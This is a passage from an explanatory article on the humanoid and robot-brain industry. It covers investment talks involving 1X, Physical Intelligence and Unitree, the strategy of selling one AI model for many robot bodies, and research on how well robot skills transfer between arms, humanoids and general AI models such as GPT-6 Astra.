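SoftBank soon emerged as another potential buyer, in a proposed deal that valued 1X at about $6 billion, according to The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X*. The year before, 1X had tried to raise $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation and got less than half the money, so investors had evidently become more cautious about its prospects.

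Anthropic held talks about acquiring Physical Intelligence in spring 2026, according to 中财网's *Anthropic机器人收购传闻再起 OpenAI是股东* (2026), although Physical Intelligence's chief executive dismissed the rumor with an emoji on Slack. NeuronFeed notes that OpenAI, as a shareholder, might have rights to information or a right of first refusal, which could complicate a sale. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has either right.

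Between 2023 and 2024, OpenAI invested in two companies that build whole robots and one that builds only the brain, so it wasn't betting on one strategy. It also considered separating its own robotics and hardware work from the rest of the company, Invezz reported in May 2026, before it reorganized the work in November.

### One brain for many bodies

A company that builds only the brain doesn't have to pay for robot factories, and it can learn from more kinds of machines. If its model can run a warehouse arm this year, the arm can bring in revenue and data while humanoids are still unreliable. This is one way out of the chicken-and-egg problem Skild's Pathak described.

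Leaving the robot's body to other companies saves less money than it might seem to, because computing, researchers and data collection are still expensive. Physical Intelligence had raised more than $1 billion by July 2026 and was reportedly discussing a valuation of $11 billion, according to 中财网. It had raised over half as much as Figure, without the cost of mass-producing a robot.

The business of selling robot brains is in some ways further along than the market for humanoids. Physical Intelligence's customers already use its models on machines such as the wheel loader in Utah. Skild said in January 2026 that its revenue had grown from zero to about $30 million within a few months of 2025. But neither company has published how often a person has to step in, so the customers are better evidence of demand than of reliability.

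A company that makes only the robot brain also has to work with the bodies other companies build. Google could improve the policy that Apptronik's Apollo uses to screw in a light bulb, but it can't by itself put better touch sensors in the robot's fingers. Its strategy depends on robot makers building good enough hands, or on good software working with less capable hands than Brooks thinks necessary.

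NVIDIA is a special case because it sells to nearly everyone. It makes the GR00T models, simulators, and the Jetson Thor computer. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches physical AI models for next-generation robots* lists Neura Robotics and Richtech Robotics among the companies that use Jetson Thor. NVIDIA profits whichever of its customers succeeds, so its decision not to sell a humanoid is weak evidence that it considers the body easy.

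### Unitree's bodies

Unitree has delivered far more humanoids than the companies developing more ambitious robot brains. It reported shipping over 5,500 in 2025. Many went to laboratories, schools and developers, who wanted a robot they could program and did not need it to already be able to clean a kitchen.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, agrees with Altman. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025, he said that existing hardware was good enough and that the AI model was the main obstacle. Wang sells hardware, so he has a commercial interest in calling it good enough. Still, his customers' results with the G1 support his claim for walking, though much less for hands.

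Separating the body from the brain also lets general AI companies buy working robots and measure their models' progress within months, without a hardware division. Anthropic tested how well Claude could help non-roboticists program robot dogs. In a June 2026 follow-up, NeuronFeed reports, newer models completed the same tasks 20 times faster than the best teams of people working with Claude had the year before.

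DeepSeek, the Chinese language-model developer, bought about 141 million yuan (roughly $21 million) of shares in Unitree's stock-market listing, according to 虎嗅. The purchase gives DeepSeek a financial interest in robot bodies, but not necessarily any influence over how Unitree designs them.

### Whether a skill works on a new robot

The two strategies depend on *transfer*, or using what a model learned on one robot to control another. A company with data from many robots would have a large advantage if transfer worked perfectly. If it failed, every new body would need its own data, which the body's maker would be best placed to collect.

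The difficulty starts with geometry. Take an arm with two links of lengths L₁ and L₂, a shoulder angle θ₁ and an elbow angle θ₂. The position of its hand is

x = L₁·cos θ₁ + L₂·cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁·sin θ₁ + L₂·sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

An arm with two 25-centimeter links and joint angles of 30 and 60 degrees puts its hand 21.7 centimeters out and 37.5 centimeters up. With 40-centimeter links, the same angles put the hand 34.6 centimeters out and 60 centimeters up. A policy that copied the joint angles from the first arm to the second would miss the mug by 26 centimeters.

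The 2026 survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* therefore describes the goal as keeping the intended result while changing how the robot achieves it. The simplest method is to have the model output the gripper's position and orientation instead of joint angles. Ordinary software on each robot then calculates the angles for its arm. Other approaches match up demonstrations from different robots, edit images so that one robot looks like another, or predict how the object should move.

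*VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) tested the gripper method on real arms. The researchers trained a vision-language model on recordings from a UR3, which has six joints, and ran it on a Flexiv arm with seven. The scenes stayed the same, and the model did not use the external camera. Across six tasks, the average success rate was 63.9% on the UR3 and 62.2% on the Flexiv. No task's success rate changed by more than 3.4 percentage points.

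The scores are consistent with 30 attempts per task, which would make the total difference three attempts out of 180. This is good evidence that a model can move from one arm to another with almost no loss, but such a move is one of the easier cases. A humanoid would have a different view of the table, its hand might have five fingers, and reaching forward could upset its balance.

*LAP* (2026) concludes that a shared way of describing movements may not be enough for larger changes, and trains a model on movements written in ordinary language, such as "move left 5 cm". A vision-language model has already learned what such phrases mean, so the training can build on that knowledge. The resulting model controlled types of robot that were not in its training data, without further training. Such phrases describe a gripper's path well, but they would be an awkward way to coordinate five fingers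 around a sponge.

Grippers differ too, and NVIDIA has trained a grasping model on many types so that it can work with new ones. Google DeepMind reported in September 2025 that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could do tasks on the Apollo humanoid that its training data showed only on a two-armed tabletop robot. These demonstrations support the strategy of using one model for many bodies, but without a comparison to a model made for Apollo, they don't show how much performance, if any, is lost in the transfer.

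### How much data the new body needs

A small amount of data from the new robot usually makes a large difference. For example, five demonstrations per task more than doubled the success rate of NVIDIA's GR00T 2. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) found something similar in simulation. Its model, VLAct, trained first on a single Franka arm and a two-armed AgileX robot, then on varying amounts of data from a GR-1 humanoid. The earlier training gave it a better start on the humanoid, although neither of the first two robots resembled one.

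A company with its own robot could easily collect a few demonstrations, but so could its customers. If five demonstrations are enough to teach a skill, owning the robot factory gives little advantage in data. The advantage would be greater for a skill that needs thousands of hours of data from one particular robot hand.

Few experiments make the most important comparison, between a model trained on many robots and one built for the robot being tested. The best known is RT-X, a 2023 project led by Google that pooled recordings from 22 types of robot. On robots with small datasets, the model trained on the pooled data succeeded 50% more often on average than the methods the laboratories had developed for those robots. On robots with large datasets, the same model did not beat one trained on that robot alone, but a much larger model trained on the pooled data did.

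RT-X suggests that shared data helps most when a company has little of its own, and that a small model can't make full use of a mixed collection. However, the robots in the test were also in the training data. π0.7's success with shirts on the large UR5e arms is a better test of a new combination of task and body, but the model was compared with human operators, not with a policy made for those arms.

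Figure also depends on transfer between different bodies, although it argues for a tight fit between brain and body. Salvador reports that Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its trials in unfamiliar homes, while a version trained without Figure's data on human behavior completed only 9%. If the two versions were otherwise alike, most of the robot's success in unfamiliar homes came from data on people, whose arms, hands and weight differ from the robot's.

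### General models on unfamiliar bodies

General AI models take the many-bodies strategy furthest, because their makers don't design them for any robot. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) argues that dedicated action models are limited by their robot training data, and that a general model can instead work out movements by reasoning about space. Its tests of GPT-6 Astra included simulated tasks for a GR-1 humanoid.

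*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* compared Astra with nine policies trained specifically to control robots, using RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks. Astra succeeded 57.1% of the time with the standard budget and 69.2% with ten times as much. The best vision-language-action model, π0.5, succeeded 28.0% of the time, and FLUX 3 Action, which combines a world model with an action output, succeeded 42.9% of the time. The dedicated policies could be trained on real recordings alone, so adapting to simulated images may have been part of their difficulty. Even so, Astra did better than they did, although it was not made for the robot.

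The advantage shrinks as tasks depend more on controlling the robot's body. The robot company Galbot tested Astra on several kinds of body in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. Astra reached 92% on a test of following directions through a building, where the robot's shape hardly matters. With a dexterous hand, it succeeded in five of ten trials when paired with a learned policy, but it struggled to coordinate the fingers by itself. On a simulated humanoid, where controllers pretrained for that body handled the movement, it beat the baseline methods on 13 of 30 tasks.

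One 30-second run of humanoid walking required 250 calls to Astra, averaging 39.86 seconds each. The calls took about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total, and the simulator paused the physics during them.

Some parts of the robot brain seem to transfer between bodies better than others. Choosing a route or a place to put the gripper carries over fairly well, while balance and finger control still need training for the particular machine. A company can therefore share a planner among many robots without much loss, but it has stronger reasons to train the fast layers that control balance and fingers together with the body. OpenAI's current arrangement, with a general model and its own hardware, would allow both. This arrangement would be harder to justify if a rival's model could learn to control the fingers of OpenAI's robot from five demonstrations.
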